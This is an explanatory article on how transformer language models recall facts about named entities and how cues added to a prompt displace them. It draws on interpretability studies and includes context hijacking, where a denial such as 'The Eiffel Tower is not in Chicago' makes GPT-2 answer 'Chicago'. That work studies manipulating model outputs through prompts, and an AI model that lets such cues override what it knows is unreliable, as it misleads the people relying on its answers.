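# When contextual cues override what a language model stores about a specific entity

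## How a transformer recalls a fact about a named entity

Large language models learn facts about particular people, places, organisations and works during training, and can reproduce many of these facts when prompted. An *entity* is the named thing, and an *attribute* is a fact about it, such as its country, employer or birthplace. A *relation* is the kind of attribute a prompt asks for ("is in the city of", "is owned by"). A model has *entity-specific knowledge* when its weights let it recall something about one entity beyond what is typical of the entity's group. This recall depends heavily on the rest of the prompt, and one extra sentence can make it fail.

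GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues put the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before this prompt, GPT-2 answered "Chicago" (*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, 2024). The added sentence is a *contextual cue*, anything in the prompt, other than the entity's name and the question, that shifts the answer. *Displacement* occurs when a model that answers correctly without the cue answers wrongly with it.

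The comparison is needed because a wrong answer alone could also mean that the model never learned the fact, or that the prompt gave it a good reason to answer differently. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used prompts that open with "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google" and then ask who developed the iPhone. A model that answers "Google" is arguably doing as the prompt instructs. Here, saying that a model "knows" a fact means that it reliably produces the right answer when nothing in the prompt favors a different one.

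### The working parts, and two ways to inspect them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the whole architecture this way. For one position and one layer:

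*new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output*

Several *attention heads* produce the attention output by copying information from earlier positions to the current one. An *MLP layer* transforms the vector at a single position and supplies much of the model's stored knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, a logit is roughly a sum of contributions from separate heads and MLP layers.

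Information moves only forward through the text, so a cue before the entity's name can change the vectors at the name itself, while a cue after the name can affect only those at later positions.

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist described a quick way to inspect the intermediate steps, called the *logit lens*. It takes a vector from a middle layer, converts it to logits as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. When GPT-2 was given the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token under the lens was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and "oregressive" in later ones. A vector can also carry information that the lens fails to show. In another test, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, yet the word ranked low under the lens until the very last layers. Ferrando and colleagues note that in some models the lens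 gives no plausible reading at all.

Unlike the logit lens, which only reads a model's internal vectors, *activation patching* changes them. A researcher replaces a vector with one from another run and checks whether the answer changes. In the illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, replacing the output of one MLP layer with its output from a different prompt flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Researchers can also insert a vector from a successful run into a corrupted one to see whether the right answer returns. In either case, a patch that has no effect does not prove that the component was inactive, because later components sometimes compensate for a disturbed one, which researchers call self-repair.

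### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Work on factual recall usually starts from a three-stage account by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each model they kept about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall with no misleading cue present.

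They first tested how information moves between positions. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced it by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the entity does, regardless of their order in the prompt.

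While information about the relation moves through the model, the vector at the last token of the entity's name accumulates associations with the entity, a process called *enrichment*. Under the logit lens, GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40 gives high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counting how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, excluding common words. The share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the output of the early MLP layers at the entity's last token in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

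The measure is loose, since a word can occur on a Wikipedia page without being an attribute of its subject. In one of the paper's examples, the top tokens for Sukarno, the Indonesian president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the lens is even roughly accurate, the enriched vector holds plausible wrong answers alongside the correct one before a prompt adds any cue.

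The model represents the relation separately from the entity. When Geva and colleagues substituted early-layer vectors at positions outside the entity's name, recall suffered less than when they did so at the name, which suggests that these positions need little processing beyond the first layers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Wang and colleagues (2024), who isolated the relation information at the final token and moved it into other prompts.

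During *extraction*, attention heads at the final position in the upper layers retrieve the attribute that fits the relation from the entity's enriched vector. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top-scoring token in an attention layer's output matched the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attribute's average rank in the entity's own vector was about 1,000, so the heads do more than pass along the top-ranked token. Attention produced no extraction for roughly three prompts in ten, so this account describes the common pattern but leaves out many facts.

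Geva and colleagues used activation patching to show that extraction depends on enrichment, because the attention heads need the enriched vector and not just the entity's name. They gave the attention layers versions of the entity's vectors from early in the network and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In GPT-2, this cut the extraction rate by up to 50%.

It is less clear how far this account applies to other models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran related tests on 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers mattered most, much as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, blocking the early attention layers also badly impaired recall, sometimes more than blocking the MLP layers did. But when the researchers disrupted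 only the most important layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the MLP layers accounted for 84% of the measured effect and the attention layers for 8%. They attribute the difference between the tests to attention's ability to route information around a blocked layer. The safest conclusion for Qwen seems to be that early layers of both kinds matter.

### Which layers does one fact need?

On this account, enrichment happens somewhere in a stretch of early layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the particular layers that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a single fact.

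Their example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the answer is "German". They first find the layer after which the model needs no further processing at the entity's name. To do this, they copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all higher layers, so those vectors stop changing. Layer 9 is the earliest layer they can copy from and still get the answer "German".

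Next they look for layers below 9 that the model can do without. They run a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English", and store its vectors. Then they send Merkel's initial vectors straight to a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with Gates's, so that any information coming from those layers points towards "English". When they jump to layer 5, the model answers "English", so layer 4 is the highest layer they can jump to and still get "German". From the output of layer 4 they can jump to layer 8 and then continue to layer 9, which gives the path 4, 8, 9. Hochman and colleagues call such a path minimal because the model no longer gives the right answer if any layer is removed from it, though a shorter path may exist.

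They repeated the search on 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly with a single token. They also ran a version that let the path end at any depth, to see whether the model had another way to reach the same fact.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average layer where it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main path: average length, counting the initial embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
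| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average layer where it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.47 | 10.47 |

A fact normally takes several layers to assemble, and no single layer holds it. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two in three main paths run through every layer up to their end. Even when Hochman and colleagues supplied the finished vector to the higher layers, putting counterfactual vectors in all the lower ones made LLaMA lose the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later tokens evidently pick up information about the entity from several depths, so enrichment does not strictly precede extraction.

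The role of the alternative paths is less certain. They appear when a researcher forces the computation off its usual course, and Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the models use them in ordinary runs. Their depth also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of Gates's, LLaMA's alternative paths ended near layer 18 instead of layer 14, while the main paths hardly moved. Still, if a fact has more than one route to the output, interfering with one route does not necessarily erase the fact. The same redundancy complicates attempts to edit facts, as the case of Tim Cook and the iPhone illustrates.

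### Checking that a cue displaced a fact

None of these experiments on recall included a misleading cue. To show that a cue displaced a fact, a researcher must first check that the model can recall the fact without the cue, and one correct response is weak evidence of that. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) generated six responses to each question, one by always taking the most probable token and five with some randomness. They treated a fact as known only if all six responses contained the right answer and as unknown if none did, and they set aside the rest.

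A model can consistently give the right answer without recalling the fact from memory. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that some categories of prompt in a widely used set of facts include the answer in the entity's name, much as "Bank of Canada" contains the country's name, so a model can answer them correctly by copying.

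The answer must then change when the cue is added, and do so more often than after a harmless change to the prompt. Simhi and colleagues used new prompts to retest Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on facts the models had previously answered correctly, and the models missed between 4% and 24% of them. Error rates were mostly highest when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions. But errors also appeared when the prompt only asked for factual, precise answers and gave one worked example. With that prompt, Llama changed the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. If a cue changes 4% of answers, a simple change of wording may therefore have the same effect.

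The measured rate of switching also depends on which questions are counted. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models that some source had chosen a particular wrong option in a multiple-choice question. GPT-5.4 gave that option 21.4% of the time overall, but 10.1% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without the cue. The larger figure combines real switches with mistakes that GPT-5.4 might have made anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra also tested a neutral filler sentence as a control, but did not report how often it alone moved answers to the same wrong option, and they acknowledge that their smallest rates have no measured noise floor.

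Some of the recorded switches may be reasonable, because an answer from a source with a good record is evidence. When the prompt described the source as correct 90% of the time, Gemma 4 31B abandoned a right answer for the source's wrong one in 58.6% of cases, compared with 1.3% when the stated figure was 20%. A model that gives weight to such a source has not necessarily lost the fact it stored.

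The most convincing further check is to restore the right answer, which a plain instruction sometimes does. Simhi and colleagues added a line telling the model to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 3% at most of the errors on unknown facts. That gap is good evidence that the two kinds of error differ.

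Intervening on a model's internals can provide more evidence about the cause, given the right controls. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, neutralised single keywords in questions about which of two people fits a description, by replacing the keyword's embedding with an average one. The models' preference between the two candidates moved about as much in questions they had answered correctly as in those they had got wrong, so sensitivity to a word is not enough to show that it caused an error. The intervention must show that removing the suspect word moves the answer towards the right candidate.

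Patching experiments can mislead in a similar way. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studies prompts that define a word in a way that conflicts with its usual associations, so the right answer comes from the prompt and the wrong one from memory. Patching in vectors from a neutral version of the same item restored the right answer's lead. Taking one of those vectors from a different item reduced the recovery in all 142 cases tested, across five models. Both patches lowered the wrong answer's score, but the mismatched patch lowered the right answer's score far more than the matched one did. An experimenter who tracked only the wrong answer would therefore have counted the mismatched patch as a success.

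## The Colosseum: how separate contributions add up to an answer

Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the open model Pythia-2.8b ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) treat this mixture as a clue to how the model finds the answer. They argue that some components promote things associated with the Colosseum, such as Rome, and others promote countries in general, even those with no particular link to it, such as Albania. On their account, "Italy" ranks first because it gets support from both.

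On the three-stage account, attention heads pick out the attribute that the relation specifies. On this additive account, most heads are less selective, and the right answer stands out only when the contributions are summed. If that is correct, a misleading cue can override a stored fact by adding enough to a wrong answer, without erasing or blocking the fact.

### Tracing a logit to its sources

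Chughtai and colleagues rely on *direct logit attribution*, which extends the logit lens from whole vectors to single components. Because the components' outputs add up, a researcher can convert each one to logits separately:

*logit for "Italy" ≈ contribution of each head + contribution of each MLP layer*

The result is approximate partly because the model rescales the final vector according to its size before the conversion, so a large output from one component slightly changes the effect of the others.

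The same trick works inside a head. A head's output at the final position is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to:

*head output = sum over tokens of (attention weight on the token × what the head copies from it)*

Converting each term to logits shows how much of the head's contribution to the logit for "Italy" comes from the entity's tokens ("The Colosseum") and how much from the relation's tokens ("is in the country of"). For example, head 22 in layer 23 adds about 1.26 to that logit, with 0.96 coming from the entity's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's.

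The dataset consists of 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, including sports, countries, capital cities and universities. For each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues also listed other attributes of the entity and other possible answers to the question. These lists matter as much as the attribution method because they help show whether a head favors the correct answer over the alternatives. If a head adds 1 to "Italy" but also adds 1 to "Spain" and "Greece", it is promoting countries in general, not using knowledge about the Colosseum.

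### Four kinds of contribution

The researchers sort heads by where their contribution to the right answer comes from, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. If more than ten times as much comes from the entity's tokens as from the relation's, they call the head a *subject head* ("subject" is their word for the entity). If the ratio is reversed, it is a *relation head*. Heads in between are *mixed heads*. The researchers admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but all three types are common. Among the ten strongest heads for each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

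Subject heads read from the entity's enriched vector and tend to retrieve the same attributes whichever attribute the prompt is about. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one of them still strongly promotes "basketball". Each subject head is fairly specialised. To find out what a head can retrieve, the researchers gave it an entity's enriched vector with attention turned fully on. Head 2 in layer 17 produced "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal. Head 9 in layer 21, which retrieves the sports of athletes, produced "fight" for the Colosseum.

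Relation heads promote many possible answers, largely independently of the entity. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the strongest relation head promoted "territory" and "countries" most, then "England" and "Netherlands", with "France" a little further down. Chughtai and colleagues tested this independence with activation patching, swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different entities. On sports prompts, the swap did no harm on average. On country prompts, one of their two measures changed slightly, so those heads are nearly but not completely independent of the entity.

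Mixed heads do both jobs, and they too can add substantial support to a wrong answer. For the Taj Mahal, the layer-23 head described above adds 1.11 to "India" but also 0.91 to "Pakistan".

The fourth contribution comes from the MLP layers at the final position, not the early ones that enrich the entity's vector. Their summed outputs promote many answers of the right type. For the Eiffel Tower, the tokens they promote most include "Niger", "Georgia" and the first part of "Burkina Faso", without favoring France over other countries.

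Across the dataset, subject heads contribute 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lower it. More than half of the logit comes from relation heads and MLP layers, which also give similar support to wrong answers of the same type. The logit for "Italy" can therefore be high but only slightly above the logit for "Spain".

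The general-purpose contributions are still necessary. When the researchers removed the subject heads' direct contribution on one set of country prompts, the model's loss (its penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose by 250%. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised it by 710%, presumably because words such as "Rome" and "ancient" then compete with the names of countries. Which heads matter more depends on the relation. On prompts about the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss by only 11%, compared with 191% for the subject heads.

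Chughtai and colleagues call recall *additive* when several components independently support the right answer, their outputs differ in kind, and the sum favors the right answer even where single components do not. Their example is an imaginary network that tests whether a number is divisible by six. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and the network outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.5. It classifies 12 and 8 correctly, although no single part tests for divisibility by six.

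### Support from another method

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar view of GPT-2 XL without relying on logits. This is the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied. Huang, Panwar and colleagues trained a second model to generate texts that produce nearly the same internal vector as a given prompt. The vector carries whatever information those texts have in common.

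Their running example is "LGA 775 is created by", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Intel" (LGA 775 is a socket for computer processors). In their simplified description, some heads promote things related to the entity, such as "chip" and "hardware", others promote companies that create things, such as "Apple" and "Nintendo", and only "Intel" is promoted by both.

This example is an illustration, and Huang and colleagues give no logits for it. Their evidence comes from inspecting 25 important heads in the upper half of the model. Six carried almost only information about the relation, five carried almost only information about the entity, and the rest varied from prompt to prompt. Heads often carried an attribute other than the one requested. For example, on a prompt about who owned a certain entity, one head's output conveyed only that the entity was related to audio.

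These findings suggest another reading of the extractions that Geva and colleagues counted. Huang and colleagues point out that an attention layer's output is itself a sum over heads, so the requested attribute can rank highest even if no single head selects it. They also warn against strong conclusions, since heads they did not inspect may work differently.

Their work also helps show when to trust direct logit attribution, which detects only a component's direct effect on the output. They tried it on heads in GPT-2 small that help to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected name stood out in 98.8% of cases for a head that writes the answer straight to the output, but in only 7.5% for one that works by influencing later heads. On factual prompts, though, direct logit attribution often also revealed the information that InversionView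 found in the upper heads, which supports using it there.

### When a cue outweighs the entity

An invented example with two candidates shows what addition would mean for a misleading cue. Suppose that knowledge of the Colosseum adds 3 to the logit for "Italy" and 0 to "Spain", and that the relation adds 1 to each because both are countries. With only two candidates, the probability of "Italy" depends on the difference between the logits:

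*probability of Italy = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))*, where *lead = logit of Italy − logit of Spain*

| | Italy | Spain | Italy's lead | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Cue adds 2 to Spain | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Cue adds 4 to Spain | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.27 |

A cue changes the answer when it favors the other candidate by more than the entity favors "Italy", which is 3 here. The relation adds the same amount to both candidates, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, although it would help "Italy" against a word such as "ancient". In all three rows, knowledge of the Colosseum still adds 3 to "Italy", so the fact remains available even when the answer is wrong.

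Facts with a smaller lead are more vulnerable. The cue that adds 2 to "Spain" leaves "Italy" ahead, but it would reverse the answer for a more obscure building with a lead of only 1. An experiment that records only the top answer would not detect the drop from 0.95 to 0.73.

A contribution can also be negative. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied questions with several right answers, such as requests to list a country's cities. The models they tested promote all the answers first, then attend to the ones already given and suppress them. A word's presence in the prompt can therefore lower its logit, and displacement depends on the net change in the gap between the logits of the right answer and its rival.

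### Testing the addition in newer models

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. These prompts show how an extra piece of context combines with knowledge of the entity, although the year is not a misleading cue, because it is a good reason to change the answer.

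The year can affect the answer by two routes. The tokens of the name can attend to it, which changes the entity's vector, or the final position can attend to it directly. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention so that both routes, only one or neither remained open. Each time they measured how far the right answer's logit rose relative to that of the same entity's answer for another year. If the routes add up, then:

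*gain from the entity route + gain from the direct route = gain with both open*

The two sides agreed to within 5% in Llama, Qwen and Ministral. In the DeepSeek model the sum fell 7% short, a statistically significant difference. Weakening the entity route did not strengthen the direct one. With both routes open, the models showed 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the remainder depended on other positions in the prompt.

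This is good evidence that the routes' contributions add together, but what happens within each route is more complicated. When the researchers copied the entity's vector from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the first year's answer rose, the second year's fell, and the entity's answers for other years hardly changed. A general shift for the year, estimated from other entities, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. In the invented example, a cue placed before the name can change the entity's own contribution of 3 instead of adding a separate term.

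On the direct route, the signal the attention heads copied from the year affected the logits almost entirely through the MLP layers at the final position. Replacing this signal with the one from the other year's prompt closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two prompts when it passed through the MLP layers, and at most 1% when it bypassed them. Direct logit attribution applied to the heads alone would miss nearly all of this effect.

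Niwa and colleagues also found that the relation strongly influences which heads read from the entity. They identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the entity changed most with the relation, then removed what those heads read from it. This changed 52% to 67% of the correct answers, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads of similar strength. The result is closer to Geva and colleagues' account than to one in which subject heads act independently. Chughtai and colleagues had found only a few cases in Pythia-2.8b where a head's attention to the entity varied intelligibly with the question.

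But they had already seen the contributions become less independent in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One head that attended only to the relation's tokens promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. Evidently, information about the entity had moved into the relation's tokens first. The contributions may still be summed at the end, but they can depend on one another.

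### How far the arithmetic reaches

The original evidence is narrow. Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with one model, short prompts and very categorical facts. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the ten highest logits, and it usually ranked first. They caution that splitting contributions by source token may mislead in longer prompts, where models can store information on intermediate tokens. The newer test, by Niwa and colleagues, is similarly limited to a single English prompt format, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and facts those models already answered correctly.

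Attention is another reason a cue's effect may not simply add. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends to a cue has less attention left for the entity. Suppose the cue that adds 2 to "Spain" also reduces the entity's contribution to "Italy" from 3 to 2. Both candidates then score 3, and the probability of "Italy" is 0.50 instead of 0.73. Measuring only what the cue adds to "Spain" would understate its effect by a third.

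Chughtai and colleagues studied successful recall and did not test misleading cues, so applying their account to displacement is an extrapolation. They left prompts such as "Never say 'Paris'. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" for future work.

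## The Eiffel Tower and Chicago: when the prompt mentions a wrong answer

The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" gives a model no reason to answer "Chicago" and, if anything, rules that answer out. GPT-2's switch from "Paris" to "Chicago" is therefore a clearer case of displacement than a wrong answer to a prompt that redefines a fact. Jiang and colleagues call the effect *context hijacking*.

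The amount of text needed varied by model. A single denial worked on GPT-2 and on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The prompt for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B added another true sentence, "However, the Chicago river is in Chicago". The prompt for LLaMA-2-7B repeated the denial eight times. These prompts also began the final sentence with "Therefore", which may have contributed to the wrong answer by implying that the sentence follows from the text before it, although GPT-2 also gave "Chicago" without it.

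### A test on 21,919 facts

To see how general the effect is, Jiang and colleagues used CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 prompts that each come with a true answer and a false one. For "Eiffel Tower can be found in", the true answer is "Paris" and the false one is "Guam". They counted how often a model preferred the false answer:

*efficacy score = share of prompts for which P(false answer) > P(true answer)*

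The researchers tried two kinds of added sentence. One only names the false answer, as in "Do not think of Guam." The other denies it, as in "Hank Aaron does not play basketball," placed before a prompt about Hank Aaron's sport. They tested denials on four relations: sports, locations, native languages and twin cities. With both kinds, the score rose after one added sentence and rose further when they repeated it.

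The rise in the score matters more than the score itself, which is above zero even with no added sentence because it includes facts the model never learned. The score also compares only two answers, so it can count a prompt as hijacked even if the model's top answer is a third word. Some of the denials may also be false. For example, the template for native languages produces "Anatole France cannot speak English", which does not follow from his native language being French.

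Two variations help explain the effect. Adding the sentence "Do not think of Paris" made the models more likely to prefer "Paris", so mentioning an answer helped it even when the instruction was to avoid it. In prompts about the languages people speak, Jiang and colleagues replaced the name of the language with the name of its country. Mentioning "France" still made the models more likely to prefer "French".

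Word-for-word copying cannot explain this last result, because the added sentence did not contain "French". A head that attends to "France" and promotes words related to France could produce it, much as the subject heads in Pythia-2.8b promote both "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.

### Memory as a count of clues

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model works partly as an *associative memory*, which retrieves an item from partial clues. They studied this in an artificial task, *latent concept association*, that is simple enough to prove results about.

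Each token in the task is a string of bits, and each bit records whether some concept applies to it. With three bits there are eight tokens, from 000 to 111. The *Hamming distance* D between two tokens is the number of bits on which they differ, so 111 is at distance 1 from 110 and distance 3 from 000. The experimenter picks a right answer z\* and draws the tokens of the context at random:

*p(z | z\*) = ω × π(z | z\*) + (1 − ω) × uniform distribution*

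*π(z | z\*) is proportional to e^(−D(z, z\*)/β), for z other than z\**

A draw is a clue with probability ω and otherwise noise, which can be any token. The last token of the context is always a clue. Clues tend to lie close to the answer, and a smaller β makes distant ones rarer. If the answer is 111 and β is 1, each of the three tokens at distance 1 makes up 24% of the clues on average, each of the three at distance 2 makes up 9%, and 000 makes up 3%. The model must infer the answer from the context.

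Jiang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single attention layer can do this almost perfectly if there is no noise and the context is long enough. In their construction, attention weighs all tokens equally, so its output records what share of the context each token makes up. The *value matrix*, which transforms what a head copies, then turns these shares into scores for possible answers. If e(t) is the embedding of token t, and the embeddings of different tokens are at right angles, the matrix is:

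*W = sum over t of e(t) × (sum of e(t′) over all t′ at distance 1 from t)ᵀ*

In effect, each token in the context votes for the three tokens that differ from it by one bit:

*score of a token = combined share of the context tokens at distance 1 from it*

Suppose the context is 011, 011, 101, 101, 110. All five tokens are one bit away from 111, so 111 wins. Now add copies of 000, which is one bit away from the wrong answer 001 but three bits away from 111.

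| Context | Score of 111 (right) | Score of 001 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The five clues | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| With one 000 added | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| With two 000s added | 5/7 = 0.71 | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Adding two tokens is enough to change the answer. The context still contains all five clues for 111, but the wrong answer, 001, now has more votes. The token 001 never appears in the context, just as "French" did not appear in the sentence that made it more likely.

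The construction explains the original example less well. If both added tokens are 001, they count towards 000, 011 and 101 but not towards 001, whose score falls to 4/7, while 111 still leads with 5/7. Mentioning the wrong answer therefore doesn't raise its score, because the rule for generating clues excludes the answer itself. Jiang and colleagues found that when a model has more tokens than embedding dimensions, training gives tokens with similar bits similar embeddings. That overlap would let a mentioned token increase its own score somewhat, but the toy model still explains "France" more naturally than "Chicago".

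Transformers trained on the task came close to the construction. Replacing their learned value matrix with the one above did not reduce accuracy much, but accuracy on short contexts fell when the matrix was fixed to pass the average through unchanged. When only tokens that shared their first bit with the answer could be clues, the trained model attended mostly to those tokens. When Jiang and colleagues mixed tokens from the contexts of two different answers, the model shifted towards the second answer as more of the tokens came from that answer's context.

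These results show that a transformer layer can lose the right answer just by adding up clues, but not that GPT-2 or LLaMA loses "Paris" in this way. The task ignores word order, so it cannot represent "not", and the model's inability to handle negation is built into the task. The task also has no entities with stored attributes. Its right answer depends only on the context, whereas a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower comes from its weights and takes several layers to assemble. Jiang and colleagues caution that models with more layers behave very differently.

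### Any word already in the prompt gains

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, studied cues with much less connection to the question. They used GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and put one of four contexts before questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are":

- a related fact: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- an irrelevant fact: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
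- a random word: "Promotion"
- a counterfactual statement: "On the inside, bananas are green."

None of these contexts mentions mangoes, yet in every model the word from the context ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green") became more likely as the answer. Niu and colleagues call this *contextual entrainment*. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were the averages before and after adding the first three contexts:

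| Context | Logit of the mentioned word | Logit of the right answer | Right answer's lead | Probability of the mentioned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 7.78 → 4.45 | 0.5% → 3% |
| Irrelevant fact | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 13.63 → 7.49 | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 13.50 → 8.33 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

Niu and colleagues report a typical rise in probability of 10- to 100-fold. Their averages for irrelevant facts and random words fall in that range in all five models. Words from related facts start with a higher probability, which rises only about four- to sevenfold.

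A probability multiplied this many times can still be very small. After a random word, the right answer leads by more than 8 logits, so entrainment alone will rarely displace a strongly stored fact. But the three contexts cut the lead by 3 to 6 logits on average, which is enough to reverse a smaller lead.

A single random word before the question is enough to cause entrainment, whereas the better-known copying by *induction heads* requires a repeated cue. If "A B" appeared earlier, these heads promote "B" when "A" comes up again. Entrainment is probably useful in ordinary text, where a word that has occurred once is more likely than usual to occur again.

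The size of the boost still depends on meaning, since counterfactual statements boosted their words more than true ones did. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", Llama-3.1-8B still named the capital of Nigeria correctly, but its second choice was "Berlin" and its fourth was "Moscow". "Berlin" isn't in the prompt, so the mention of Germany evidently made its real capital more likely, much as "France" did with "French". Attributes can also spread from one person to another, as the koala and flower shop case shows.

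A related context can also help. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". After a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian, its top continuations became "Spanish", "Spain" and the beginning of "Castilian". The model already had the fact, and the extra sentence made clear what kind of answer to give. On questions about national languages, related facts raised the average probability of the right answer from 23% to 56%. On questions about which continent a landmark is on, they lowered it from 36% to 28%. A context that boosts a wrong answer may therefore still make the right one more likely, depending on how ambiguous the question was.

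### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 26 models from seven families, including models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. Instead of a single word, they scored the whole context sentence as a possible response to the question. Their measure is the average change in log-probability over the sentence's tokens:

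*entrainment = mean log P(token | context, question, earlier tokens of the sentence) − mean log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the sentence)*

Sentences in the prompt, including false ones, became more likely as responses. This increase does not come from entrainment alone, because once the first words of a sentence reappear, induction heads can copy the rest.

Liu and Chu also let some of the models answer freely and checked whether each response contained the right answer. In a typical prompt, "Paris is part of France" came before "Which country is Tokyo in?"

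| Model | Accuracy without context | Accuracy after a true statement about another entity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% |

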